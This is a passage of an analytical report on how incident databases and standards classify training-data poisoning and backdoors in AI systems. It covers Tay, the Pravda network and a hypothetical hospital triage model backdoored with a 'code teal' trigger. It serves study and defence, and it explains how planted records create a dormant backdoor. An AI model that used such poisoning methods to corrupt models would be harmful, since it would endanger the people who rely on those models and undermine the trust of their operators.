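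Confidential reports could fill the largest gap in the public case studies of poisoning. A company that finds planted examples before they cause loss has little reason to announce it, but other developers who use the same dataset need to know quickly. A confidential report could identify the dataset and the trigger for them without making either public.

Confidentiality encourages companies to report but limits what outsiders can learn. A member might see several reports of backdoors in working products, while a researcher using the public case studies would still find mostly exercises. MITRE has made it easier to submit case studies to ATLAS and now updates it monthly, so the public record may become somewhat more complete. That depends on victims detecting the poisoning and agreeing to publication.

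## When does the AI Incident Database accept a poisoning case?

The editors of the AI Incident Database work from published accounts, and they apply the same tests to a poisoning case as to a car crash or a deepfake scam. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out those tests. The current edition is version 2, dated October 1, 2026.

The guide defines an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. An AI issue is an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes issues as often being "incidents waiting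 to happen", a description that fits a dormant backdoor well. The paper also sets out a plan to harmonise the category with the OECD's hazards.

### The five questions

Editors ask five questions to decide whether a case is an incident. The table gives the answers for the backdoored spam filter in June and after the clerk paid the false invoice in October.

| Question | June | After the payment |
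|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes: somebody planted 50 emails and the company retrained on them | Yes: a false invoice got through and a clerk paid it |
| Can we identify an AI system? | Yes, the filter | Yes, the filter |
| Did the system help cause the harm? | There is no harm to others yet | Yes, by failing to stop the invoice |
| Is there harm or credible near harm? | Probably not | Yes, a financial loss |
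| Is the evidence adequate? | Only if somebody has found the backdoor and published the finding | Only if a public source describes the fraud and the filter's part in it |

For the third question, Atherton and McGregor suggest a "but-for" test, in which an editor considers whether this specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The system need not be the main cause. The spam filter's failure to catch the invoice counts as an omission. The invoice would still have arrived if the company had no filter, so the editor has to imagine a filter that caught it.

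The but-for test applies to the AI system's part in the harm, not to the poison's part in the system's behaviour. An editor can therefore accept the October fraud without knowing why the filter failed. This makes a poisoning case easier to get into the database, but it also means a record can be correct without mentioning poisoning.

The requirement that the AI component help cause the harmful event also tends to exclude cases in which the only harm is to the AI system itself. Atherton and McGregor count damage to "intangible property" as harm, which arguably includes damage to a model. But a corrupted model that has not yet affected anybody has not helped cause that damage. The database's criteria are therefore close to the narrow reading of the OECD definition.

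Version 2 added "Information integrity" to the harmed interests that editors can list for an accepted incident. The tag doesn't help a case qualify, but it could apply to poisoning. It refers to the reliability of a bounded record system or information environment, and a training dataset could be one. The wording is close to what security staff mean by integrity.

The guide also has a rule for counting incidents, which the OECD definition lacks. A "variant" is a separate event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harms. If ten companies train ten different models on one poisoned dataset and each model harms somebody, editors would normally treat the harms as separate incidents, because the systems differ, and link them as related. Editors can also create one record for the whole campaign if it was a bounded operation.

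### When somebody catches the poison in time

Near harm counts as an incident if the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system prevented it. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't. The guide has no example of a poisoned dataset, but its rules suggest these results for the spam filter.

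| What stops the attack | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March: the company's data-cleaning tool removes the 50 emails | Issue at most | A built-in safeguard worked as designed |
| March: an outside researcher spots the emails before retraining | Issue | The help was external, but the filter had not yet learned anything dangerous |
| June: an outside researcher finds the backdoor in the working filter | Issue, or arguably near harm | The filter was dangerous, but nobody had sent the trigger |
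| October: a second check inside the filter blocks the invoice | Usually not near harm | A built-in safeguard again |
| October: a bank employee stops the payment | Near harm, so an incident | An outsider intervened after the fraud had reached its target |

The guide's definition of an AI system includes databases, human operators and organisational workflows. The company's data-cleaning tool is therefore probably part of the system, and the engineer who checks its results may be too. Poisoning discovered by an outsider is more likely to count, but only once the poisoned model is able to hurt somebody.

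This is a reasonable way to keep routine successes out of an archive of harm, but it makes the archive a poor record of attacks, because two companies could face the same attacker and only the one with weaker defences would appear. If the attacker had broken into the company's storage to plant the emails, all five rows would be cybersecurity incidents under the 2014 federal Act.

### Exploits and proofs of concept

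Section 8.7 of the guide, on security weaknesses, generally treats a vulnerability report as an issue unless someone has exploited the vulnerability and caused harm. The case becomes an incident when attackers use the weakness, when a real target becomes part of a credible chain of events towards harm, or when unsafe permissions lead to actual unauthorised access, disclosure, manipulation or control.

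The March planting alone is probably not an incident, because the fourth of the five questions requires harm or near harm. The phrase "when attackers use the weakness" would cover the planting if read alone, since somebody did exploit the company's open pipeline, but the five questions still apply.

Failed attacks can qualify. Atherton and McGregor accept an attempted exploit as near harm if a real target was in a documented chain and an outside intervention, an independent circumstance or a "failed step" prevented the damage. The failed-step condition could matter for backdoors in language models, which often fire on only some attempts. If an attacker sent the trigger to a customer's AI agent and the backdoor didn't fire, an editor could treat that as near harm. The guide also warns editors not to treat every blocked probe as a near miss.

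Most published work on poisoning doesn't qualify as an incident, because the guide presumes against including proof-of-concept demonstrations that led to no harm or credible near harm outside the test. Its standard example of an issue is a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack, and the 250-document study closely fits that description. ATLAS would give such a demonstration a full case study and mark it as an exercise. The presumption isn't absolute, so a demonstration that hurt somebody outside the laboratory could still become an incident.

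### Security and harm on one record

Section 2.5 describes three "lenses" for reading an incident. Misuse means somebody intentionally uses AI to cause harm. Failure means a system does something harmful that it was not supposed to do. Security means an attacker exploits a vulnerability or an unsafe set of permissions. Atherton and McGregor call the lenses analytical aids "rather than mutually exclusive record types".

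The October fraud fits at least two of them. An attacker exploited the way the filter learned, and the filter then failed. An editor can use both descriptions, whereas the exclusive reading of NIST's two proposed categories would require choosing one. If a poisoned dosing model injured a patient, an editor would still record the injury and could add that an attacker was responsible.

The lenses apply only after a case has qualified through harm or near harm, so a security compromise that caused neither has no incident record to view through either lens. The guide's list of incident fields also has no field for the lens, so whether anyone can find the security side of a case depends on how the editor wrote the description and chose the tags.

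### The "Jewish baby strollers" search results

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1057* concerns Google Images searches for "Jewish baby strollers" that returned antisemitic pictures. The record describes the results as allegedly caused by a coordinated hate-speech campaign involving users of the message board 4chan. It lists Jewish people and Google Images users as the harmed parties and dates the incident to August 15, 2017.

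One of the two attached reports is JTA's *A Google search for ‘Jewish baby strollers’ yields anti-Semitic images*, from 2020. The images showed portable ovens, an allusion to the Holocaust. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how hate speech spreads online, had found at least a dozen 4chan images from August and September 2017 that paired such ovens with the phrase. Its researchers thought the cause could be a coordinated "raid" or an ordinary antisemitic meme that had spread and that the search engine had picked up.

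Google told JTA that its image search largely matches the words in a query to the words beside an image on a web page. Nobody sells a product called a Jewish baby stroller, so the closest matches were hateful pages, a situation Google called a "data void". On that account, the campaign added pages to the search index, the catalogue that a search engine consults, and the index recorded them accurately. Neither Google's explanation nor the researchers' shows that a model learned from the posts.

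This resembles poisoning because an attacker who mislabels training images also pairs pictures with the wrong words. An older version of the record, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 88*, includes a description in which antisemitic groups "tagged" the images and the algorithm relied on the tags. That would have been training-data poisoning if Google had trained an image classifier on the tags, but if it only looked them up, the attackers manipulated search results.

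JTA also describes a 2016 campaign that may have come closer. Extremists replaced slurs in their comments with the names of technology companies, hoping that a Google tool for detecting slurs would start to censor the word "Google". If the tool learned from such comments, this was an attempt to poison its training data. The campaign didn't work, and JTA mentions no outside intervention that prevented harm, so it would probably not count as near harm.

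The stroller case qualifies as an incident whether or not 4chan users planned it, because the harm to people searching for the phrase would be the same. Without Google's ranking, they would not have seen the pictures in the same way.

### The Pravda network

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 968* covers the network of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims. The entry had 27 reports attached in July 2026. Its description calls the tactic "LLM grooming" and says that it "manipulates AI training data to embed Russian propaganda".

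NewsGuard's own article, *Report 4853* in the AI Incident Database, refers to retrieved data rather than training data. But one of the attached reports, from the news site Meduza, says the articles entered the chatbots' training data. So does the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, an entry in a separate tracker of foreign interference.

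The best evidence for retrieval is that the chatbots cited Pravda sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's domains cited by popular chatbots, on Wikipedia and in the notes that X users attach to posts. A chatbot that links to a page has usually just looked it up. That doesn't rule out training, because the sites were also open to the crawlers that collect training text. One test would be to ask the same questions with web search switched off. If a chatbot still repeated a claim that appeared only on the network's sites, it probably learned the claim in training.

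The record describes Pravda as a "purported" disinformation network that "allegedly" infiltrated AI models, but it states the more doubtful claim about training data without qualification. Under the guide's rules, a description should leave out technical claims that the sources do not establish.

The date is also uncertain. The editor chose February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as an approximate start for the wider operation, known as Portal Kombat. But the editor's notes also cite a finding by the French agency VIGINUM that the first Pravda sites appeared between April and December of that year. DFRLab traces the network's pro-Kremlin content back to 2014. These dates all refer to the campaign, while NewsGuard measured harm in chatbot answers and published its report in March 2025.

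The two records identify the people behind the manipulation differently. The Pravda record lists the Russian government and several propaganda groups as "deployers" of ChatGPT, Gemini and the other chatbots. This follows the guide, which includes attackers and campaign operators among possible deployers, but it gives the odd impression that Russia ran the products. The stroller record lists Google as both developer and deployer, and mentions 4chan's users only in the description. A search of the database by attacker would therefore find only the Pravda record.

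### Other records

Clear cases of training-data poisoning are hard to find in the AI Incident Database. Incident 1044 concerns training data, but it describes accidental contamination rather than poisoning. Researchers traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in scientific papers to a scanning error that had merged unrelated words. Language models including GPT-3 and GPT-4 could reproduce the phrase.

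The database may well contain other poisoning cases. An editor might have described one as manipulation, contamination or a failed detection, and a search for "poisoning" would not find it.

The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a more deliberate attempt, from June 2026. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai planted fake stories online, and DuckDuckGo's AI search feature then reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Under the guide, a false answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error. A news channel apparently repeated this story, so the case has a better chance of qualifying as an incident. The OECD's monitor lists the cause as "poisoned training or input data", which leaves open whether any training was involved. Retrieval is more likely because this was a search feature.

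### Do the database's labels include poisoning?

Outside organisations and researchers contribute classification schemes, called taxonomies, to the AI Incident Database and are responsible for their content. The database's *List of taxonomies* has three: CSET, GMF and MIT. Filtering by their labels is one of the main ways to search the archive by type of case.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, produced two editions of its classification scheme. The first, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, sorts causes into three kinds. "Specification" means the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator intended. "Robustness" means the system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs. "Assurance" means nobody could adequately monitor or control it. A backdoor could fit all three, but none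 of them indicates an attack.

The intent field in the first edition does not reliably identify sabotage. Harm is classed as deliberate if the system acted as expected from the point of view of somebody responsible for it, and as an accident otherwise. By that rule, the harm from the company's poisoned spam filter was an accident. In the stroller case, the annotators marked the harm as deliberate, possibly because they had listed the "raid" alongside Google as a purveyor of the technology.

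The second edition of CSET's taxonomy concentrates on harm. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, which depends more on social norms. CSET applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped. Newer poisoning cases will have no CSET labels unless somebody resumes the work.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault led to the harm. Pittaras and McGregor designed it with open tags in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, so an annotator could add "data poisoning" if a case called for it. The most common known failure on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents, and poisoning is not among the top five.

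GMF is probably the best of the three for suspected poisoning because annotators can record a suspicion without presenting it as fact. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the supporting text. About half the labels in the first 41 incidents were "potential", since news reports seldom contain much technical detail. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels, out of more than 750 in the database at the time.

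The MIT scheme, from the university's AI Risk Repository, has wider coverage. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines 23 subdomains of risk, none specifically for poisoning. The nearest is 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", which includes manipulating a system so that it behaves unsafely.

Neither disputed case has that label. An automated classifier put both under 4.1, which covers people using AI systems for large-scale disinformation, surveillance or censorship. That roughly fits the Pravda case, but in the stroller case 4chan users exploited a weakness in a search engine. A test copy of the stroller record, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1019*, has a different MIT label, 1.2, for exposure to toxic content. The guide lets an editor read a case as both disinformation and a security attack, but each version of the record shows only one MIT subdomain, so filtering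 for security attacks misses a case filed under disinformation.

The scheme also records when a risk arose. Of the 988 incidents with a timing label, 958 are marked as post-deployment and 22 as pre-deployment. Pravda is among the 958, and the post-deployment label fits retrieval better than it fits the record's claim about training data. The small pre-deployment figure is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because people usually notice the harm, and journalists write about it, after a product is in use.

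### Poisoning that stays private

Every incident needs at least one source, and the editors rely mainly on news reports, court filings and other public documents. Atherton and McGregor warn that prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language stories are likely to be overrepresented, while harm inside private organisations may be underrepresented. They add that a sector with no recorded incidents may still have had some.

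The AI Incident Database is especially likely to miss poisoning. Before a case can appear there as poisoning, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, trace the system's behaviour to planted data and publish the finding. Often only the company that owns the model can trace the behaviour to the data, and it has good reasons not to publish what it finds.

The sabotage at ByteDance shows that a case can become public by chance. According to TechNode (2024), it happened in the summer, but the company made its statement only after a report circulated on WeChat in October. The company denied any effect on its online operations or commercial projects and said rumours of losses in the millions of dollars were exaggerated. If the company's account is accurate, the case would probably fail the guide's third question, because the models were the target and did not harm anybody.

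The database may already contain poisoning cases recorded as something else. If the spam filter's owner had reported only that the filter missed a false invoice, an editor could have accurately recorded a failed detection with no reason to suspect an attack. Paeth and colleagues expect gaps like this even where reporting is mandatory, because developers do not always know the relevant facts. A company may have kept too few logs to reconstruct what its system did, or an attacker may have destroyed the logs.

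## How do the four schemes classify the same cases?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a good case for comparison because both ATLAS and the AI Incident Database record it. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016. Within hours it was posting that Hitler had been right, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

MITRE marks its case study "Tay Poisoning" as an Incident and names 4chan users as the attackers. According to the case study, Tay used its conversations as training data. The attackers skewed that data with the "repeat after me" command, which made Tay repeat whatever they typed. Tay then began using the same language, unprompted, with people who had no part in the attack.

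The AI Incident Database's description of *Incident 6* covers the offensive tweets and Tay's removal but doesn't mention an attack. The record lists Twitter users as the harmed party and Microsoft as both developer and deployer. An automated classifier labelled the cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional". But in one of the record's 28 attached reports, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

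The two records are compatible because one covers what people did to Tay and the other covers the abuse it posted. Tay would probably still qualify for the database today, because it posted abuse repeatedly and in public. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that an offensive chatbot reply is not enough to count as an incident, and that they should look for something more, such as repeated harmful interaction. The case is also an AI incident under the OECD definition, because the OECD treats hate speech as a breach of fundamental rights.

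### Did Tay learn from its users?

NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS both treat Tay as poisoning, which is accurate only if Tay learned from users' messages, so that the users corrupted its training data. If Tay only repeated the messages on command, the users changed individual replies but not the model.

The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer argued in *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) that users had dictated nearly all the offensive tweets. He looked at tens of thousands of them but published only a small, non-random sample, so readers can't check his conclusion. He calls the "repeat after me" command a backdoor, meaning a feature that the developers left unprotected, not hidden behaviour planted through training data.

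Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the timeline of Tay's launch day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). 4chan users started a thread about Tay at 11:00 and taunted it for almost six hours without, in his view, corrupting it. At 16:50 someone discovered "repeat after me" by accident, and five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan. Thomas first called this poisoning because he assumed that Tay stored the dictated text and reused it, which is essentially MITRE's account. He then searched for later reuse, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update.

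The magazine Reason (2016) provides some contrary evidence, reporting that Tay also drew on racist remarks when it answered other people. Its main support was a developer's comment that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. The comment shows that Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations, but not that Tay learned these remarks within a day.

Some of Tay's offensive tweets were clearly not dictated by users. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay could have produced that sentence without learning anything from its users. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft had built Tay's language on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and a model trained on such text can combine names and ideas badly on its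 own.

Accounts differ on what kind of system Tay was. A WIRED article archived in the AI Incident Database says it was probably a neural network. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft, called it a search engine. If the commenter was right, Tay could have repeated users' stored messages in later replies without any training.

| Where an offensive tweet came from | What users changed | Training-data poisoning? | Harm to people who saw it? |
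|---|---|---|---|
| Tay learned it from users' messages | The data behind later replies | Yes | Yes |
| A user dictated it | One reply | No, though still an attack | Yes |
| Tay produced it from text collected before launch | Nothing | No, and perhaps no attack | Yes |

Dictation probably explains most of the worst tweets, and learning may explain some of the others. Microsoft says only that the attackers "exploited a vulnerability", which fits either explanation, and its statement includes no analysis of Tay's logs. Those logs might settle the question. Thomas quotes another developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after launch, and who used the logs to trace the change to one hostile user.

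The label "poisoning" is older than ATLAS. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page* reproduces case studies from ATLAS's forerunner, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, including the claim that Tay's "training data was poisoned". The entry cites an article in *IEEE Spectrum* and Microsoft's statement, which doesn't mention training data. The entry doesn't mention "repeat after me" either, which MITRE's current version presents as the means of poisoning.

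If users only dictated Tay's tweets, the case would belong under attacks on a deployed model in NIST's taxonomy, and MITRE would have to change the technique and title it gives the case. Its classification under the OECD definition and in the AI Incident Database would stay the same because the harm would be the same. It would also stay in the first of NIST's 2026 working categories, which includes both data poisoning and malicious inputs.

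### A backdoored triage model

Tay caused public harm within hours of its launch, so this section uses a hypothetical case to show how the schemes treat a long delay. In it, a university team maintains a public dataset of emergency department notes, each labelled with how urgently the patient needed care. In January, an outsider uses a stolen password to add 300 false records. Each contains the phrase "code teal" and has the lowest urgency label, whatever the symptoms. A hospital has already scheduled the fine-tuning of a triage model on this dataset for February. The model ranks patients using the forms they fill in on arrival.

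After training, the model ranks patients well, except that it sends anyone who writes "code teal" to the back of the queue. In one version of the case, a tester finds the backdoor in March and the hospital scraps the model. In the other, nobody finds it and the hospital puts the model into service in April. In June the outsider posts online that writing "code teal" gets people seen faster. Two patients having heart attacks write it, wait for hours and suffer lasting damage that prompt treatment would have prevented.

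The table shows the label each scheme would support at each stage if all the facts were public. Words in quotation marks come from the schemes. In the ATLAS column, the quotations for the trained model are from MITRE's *Poison AI Model*. The quotations in the last column are from the slides by Raunak and Cihon. An asterisk marks a label that depends on interpretation.

| Stage | OECD definition | NIST's attack taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | AI Incident Database | NIST's 2026 working categories |
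|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples planted (January) | Hazard*: "could plausibly lead to" an incident | Data poisoning: the attacker controls part of the training data | Incident*: an attacker manipulated training data | Issue*: harm "has yet to occur or be detected" | AI cybersecurity incident*: "imminently jeopardizes" integrity |
| Model trained (February) | Hazard*, or incident if the damaged model is "harm to property" | Backdoor poisoning: the model responds to the trigger | Incident*: "training the model on poisoned data" | Issue: harm "has yet to occur or be detected" | AI cybersecurity incident: integrity is "actually" in jeopardy |
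| Backdoor found before release (March) | Hazard*, or incident if the cost of retraining is "harm to property" | Backdoor poisoning, as before | Incident*, as before | Issue*: no "real target" was close to harm | AI cybersecurity incident, as before |
| Model released, backdoor dormant (April) | Hazard*, with the same doubt about property | Backdoor poisoning, as before | Incident: a real attack on a working system | Issue: harm "has yet to occur or be detected" | AI cybersecurity incident, as before |
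| Backdoor triggered, patients harmed (June) | Incident: the system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury | Backdoor poisoning, as before | Incident, with steps added for the trigger and the harm | Incident: an "alleged harm" to people | AI cybersecurity incident, and perhaps AI-induced too*: "aside from compromise" |

Several of the January classifications are uncertain because no model has learned from the data yet. The OECD's definition of a hazard and the database's definition of an issue both assume an AI system that could do harm, but in January there is only a corrupted dataset and a plan to use it. An older MITRE definition of the poisoning technique refers to datasets "used by an AI model", and no model uses this one until February. The cybersecurity category requires a judgment about whether a training run a month away makes the danger imminent.

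The ATLAS verdicts stay uncertain until release for a different reason. The organisers of ATLAS's forerunner asked contributors for attacks on production, commercial systems, and the triage model did not enter production until April. MITRE doesn't seem to apply that rule strictly now, since ATLAS includes the study of web addresses in public datasets, which involved no working product. An attack stopped before release could therefore probably enter ATLAS as an Incident, but the published marks don't guarantee it.

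The March discovery is hard to classify under the harm-based schemes. The model can no longer hurt anyone once the hospital has deleted it, so "could plausibly lead to" and "has yet to occur" fit less well than they did before the deletion. The dataset remains dangerous, and other hospitals may still be using it. The hazard or issue is therefore better attached to the dataset and its future users than to this hospital's model.

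In June, only the classification under NIST's working categories is open to dispute, because Raunak and Cihon word the second category in two ways in their slides, and one wording can be read as excluding harm from a compromised model.

### Where the schemes disagree

The attack can be classified under NIST's taxonomy in January. The classification becomes more specific in February and does not change after that. The cybersecurity category also applies from January or February onwards. Under the AI Incident Database's definition, and under the OECD's if "harm to property" is read narrowly, there is no incident until June. The same attack therefore counts as an incident four or five months earlier under a definition based on compromise than under one based on harm.

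Most of the disagreement is about the months between February and June, when the model is certainly compromised but has certainly not hurt a patient. This is an incident under the approach that counts compromise, but not under the one that counts harm. Under the OECD definition, there is also a dispute over whether damage to the model is itself harm. By June, everybody would accept that something reportable has happened and would disagree only about how to classify it.

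Each label becomes correct on the date given, which may be long before anyone can apply it. If the backdoor goes unnoticed, the hospital has a cybersecurity incident from February at the latest but learns of it only in June, after the patients have been hurt. By then the schemes differ only on which date to record. They differ more visibly if the tester finds the backdoor in March, because the hospital then knows that it has had a cybersecurity incident and that nobody has been harmed.

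The classifications also depend on different facts. Suppose the 300 false records had come from a faulty conversion script instead of an outsider. NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS would no longer cover the case, because there was no attack, and in June the hospital would simply have an AI-induced incident. The OECD and database columns would stay much the same in every row. An approved test by the hospital's own security team would be an Exercise in ATLAS, but if the test model reached patients by mistake and injured them, the harm-based schemes would still classify this as an incident.

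### What happens to the counts

Anyone who combines these sources to count poisoning incidents has to decide when two records describe the same event. Tay appears in ATLAS, in the AI Incident Database and, according to MITRE's references, in the AI Vulnerability Database, where it is listed as a vulnerability. Matching records automatically by date or title would miss the duplicate, because MITRE lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" and dates it March 23, while the AI Incident Database lists it as "TayBot" and dates it March 24. An analyst can remove the duplicates by following MITRE's links to the other records.

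Even linked records can give the same case different statuses, as an example that doesn't involve poisoning shows. Researchers found that ChatGPT sometimes recommends software packages that don't exist, which would let an attacker publish malware under the invented names. They uploaded an empty package under one such name and tracked more than 30,000 downloads. MITRE marks the case study as an Exercise but links it to Incident 731 in the AI Incident Database, so an analyst who merges the two records has to choose whether to count the case as a test or an incident.

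An analyst who relies on other organisations' descriptions instead of MITRE's classifications can also count tests as attacks. Trend Micro calls its study of exposed models a "real-world data poisoning attack", although MITRE classifies it as an Exercise.

When there are few cases, the definition of poisoning can determine whether any are counted. Of the ATLAS incidents examined earlier, only Tay and VirusTotal mainly concern training data. The forerunner's account of VirusTotal, on Hack Liberty, includes the claim that the altered files poisoned a dataset used by machine-learning models, but no test showing that a model had changed. A count limited to cases with public proof that a model learned from planted data might include neither incident.

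The unit of counting matters as much as the definition. Suppose ten hospitals fine-tune models on the dataset with the "code teal" records. Four find the backdoor before release, five release their models but withdraw them after a warning, before anyone is hurt, and at the tenth the two patients are injured.

| Rule for counting | Number of incidents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI cybersecurity category | 10 | Each hospital has a compromised model |
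| OECD definition, narrow reading | 1 | Only one model led to injury; the others are hazards |
| MITRE ATLAS | Probably 1 | One case study can cover a whole campaign |
| AI Incident Database | 1 or 2 | Editors may record the injuries, the campaign or both |

The ATLAS figure is an inference from how MITRE has handled other campaigns. MITRE put months of attacks on several organisations' exposed computing clusters into one case study, ShadowRay. The AI Incident Database could have two records because Atherton and McGregor allow one for a bounded campaign and another for an event within it, if each is useful separately. The same news report can support both. NIST's attack taxonomy, written to inform other standards and practice guides, isn't in the table because it has no list of events to count.

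Someone who merged the four lists without removing duplicates would count this one attack as at least 13 incidents. After removing duplicates, they could justify a count of one if they were counting attacks, or ten if they were counting compromised models.

Comparing trends is risky for the same reason. Suppose the attacker does the same thing a year later, but all ten hospitals now test their models thoroughly and find the backdoor before release. The number of AI cybersecurity incidents is still ten, but the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database falls to zero. If the hospitals had previously missed some backdoors, better testing could even increase the number of recorded cybersecurity incidents while the number of harm incidents fell.

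## What would a dual-classification rule say, and what are the alternatives?

Dual classification means testing each event separately for security compromise and for harm, and giving it every label it earns. None of the four schemes has such a rule. The AI Incident Database's "lenses" come closest, but editors use them only after a case has qualified through harm. A full rule could combine definitions that already exist:

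- Compromise test: did the event compromise, or imminently threaten, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its data, without authority? If so, it is a security incident.
- Harm test: did the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead to harm? If so, it is an AI incident. If it didn't but plausibly could, it is an AI hazard.

The answer to one question doesn't affect the answer to the other. The table covers the triage model that learned from 300 planted records to send anyone who writes "code teal" to the back of the queue. It also covers the variant in which a faulty script, not an attacker, corrupted the records.

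| | No harm, and none plausible | Harm plausible | Harm has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | Researchers poison their own model in a laboratory and delete it | The hospital releases a model trained on the faulty script's records | That model delays a patient's treatment, and the patient gets worse |
| Compromise | The hospital deletes the backdoored model, and the university cleans the dataset | The backdoor lies dormant in the working model | Two patients with heart attacks wait for hours |

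The laboratory test gets no label. The June injuries count as both a security incident and an AI incident, while the dormant backdoor counts as a security incident and an AI hazard.

A dual rule needs the narrow reading of the OECD's "harm to property", in which damage to the model doesn't itself count as harm. The two tests are independent only on that reading. On the broad reading, a poisoned model would usually pass both, so the extra label would add little.

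Giving an incident both labels also doesn't prove that the compromise caused the harm. The triage model could contain a dormant backdoor and misjudge a child's fever for unrelated reasons. Whoever keeps the record should list these as separate events or note that no link is known.

Investigators will often need a third answer, "not yet known". The hospital can see in June that patients have been harmed, but it may take weeks to find the planted records. It can apply the AI incident label immediately and add the security label later. The rule doesn't resolve disputes about how either test applies, such as whether someone who publishes misleading pages on their own website lacks authority to affect a stranger's model.

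### Giving each event a single label

Exclusive classification puts each event in only one category, so it needs a rule for events that fit more than one. Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories at NIST, one for compromise and one for harm "aside from compromise". If that phrase excludes attacked systems from the harm category, an event that involves both belongs under compromise. NIST divided its May 2026 workshop the same way, with one session and one set of discussion groups on attacked systems, and another of each on misuse and malfunction.

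A tie-breaker could instead give priority to harm. The people who handle AI accidents would then take the June injuries, but a count of attacks would leave out any that hurt somebody. If compromise takes priority, injuries caused by an attacker are missing from the count of injuries involving AI.

Other fields in an incident record can preserve some of the information that a single incident type leaves out. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, list "Security Breach" as one type beside "Network Disruption" and four others. If an attacker poisoned a model that manages a phone network and the network failed, an editor limited to one type would have to choose between those two. But the schema also has fields for the cause of failure, which can be a security vulnerability, and for the type of harm. The editor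 could choose "Network Disruption" and still record the attack as its cause. The schema has only one incident date, though, so it can't record how long the model was compromised before the network failed.

### One broad category

Another option is to call everything an AI incident, whether or not a system was compromised. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, does this in its guidance for organisations that use AI. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system directly or indirectly causes "immediate or potential harm to people or property". The guidebook lists backdoors and data poisoning as intentional causes, and data drift, discrimination and user error as unintentional ones.

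The main practical argument for a broad category is that responders often have to act before they know the cause. Brennen warns that it can take weeks to work out why an AI system went wrong, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The hospital would need to move patients to human triage whether an attacker or a faulty script had corrupted the records, so the first hours of the response don't depend on how the incident is classified.

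In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents also seems to favour a single category, since only about eight (5%) involved an attacker. An organisation might reasonably decide not to build a separate process for so few cases. However, public reports miss undiscovered backdoors, so the low share is a poor guide to how many models attackers have compromised.

The definition also fits dormant backdoors poorly, because it starts from the system's behaviour. Brennen lists backdoors as a source of AI incidents, but in April the triage model ranks patients well and has done nothing undesirable. "Potential harm" might cover it, but then the same count would include a model that has hurt nobody and one that has injured two people.

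CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* divides a similarly broad field into three intentional types of harm (harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems) and three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm). The June case could involve more than one type. An attacker caused the model to misrank the patients, but if a nurse saw a man clutching his chest and left him in the queue, that would also be a failure of human oversight. CSET concludes that no single approach to prevention will work for all six types, so a broad category still needs subdivisions once the emergency is over.

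### Extending cybersecurity response to AI

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) adds AI to existing cybersecurity practice instead of replacing it. It defines cybersecurity incidents and AI incidents separately, using the wording of the 2014 US federal Act for the former. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or an organisation will tolerate.

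An event can meet both definitions. The triage model meets the first by February and the second in June, much as it would under a dual rule. The Institute expects overlap, because responders often detect an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident and realise only during analysis that the AI system was involved. If a backdoor is well hidden, the hospital may instead notice the harm first and discover the compromise afterwards, so its patient-safety staff need a way to call in the security team.

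The Institute assesses an organisation's readiness on two scales: how well it can observe what an AI system is doing, and how well it can control it. The hospital can switch its model off but can't see why it misranks some patients. The *Approach Book* calls this combination "Limited Observation" and warns that it leads to excessive countermeasures. The hospital might, for example, shut down every model trained on the same computers when only one had learned from the planted records.

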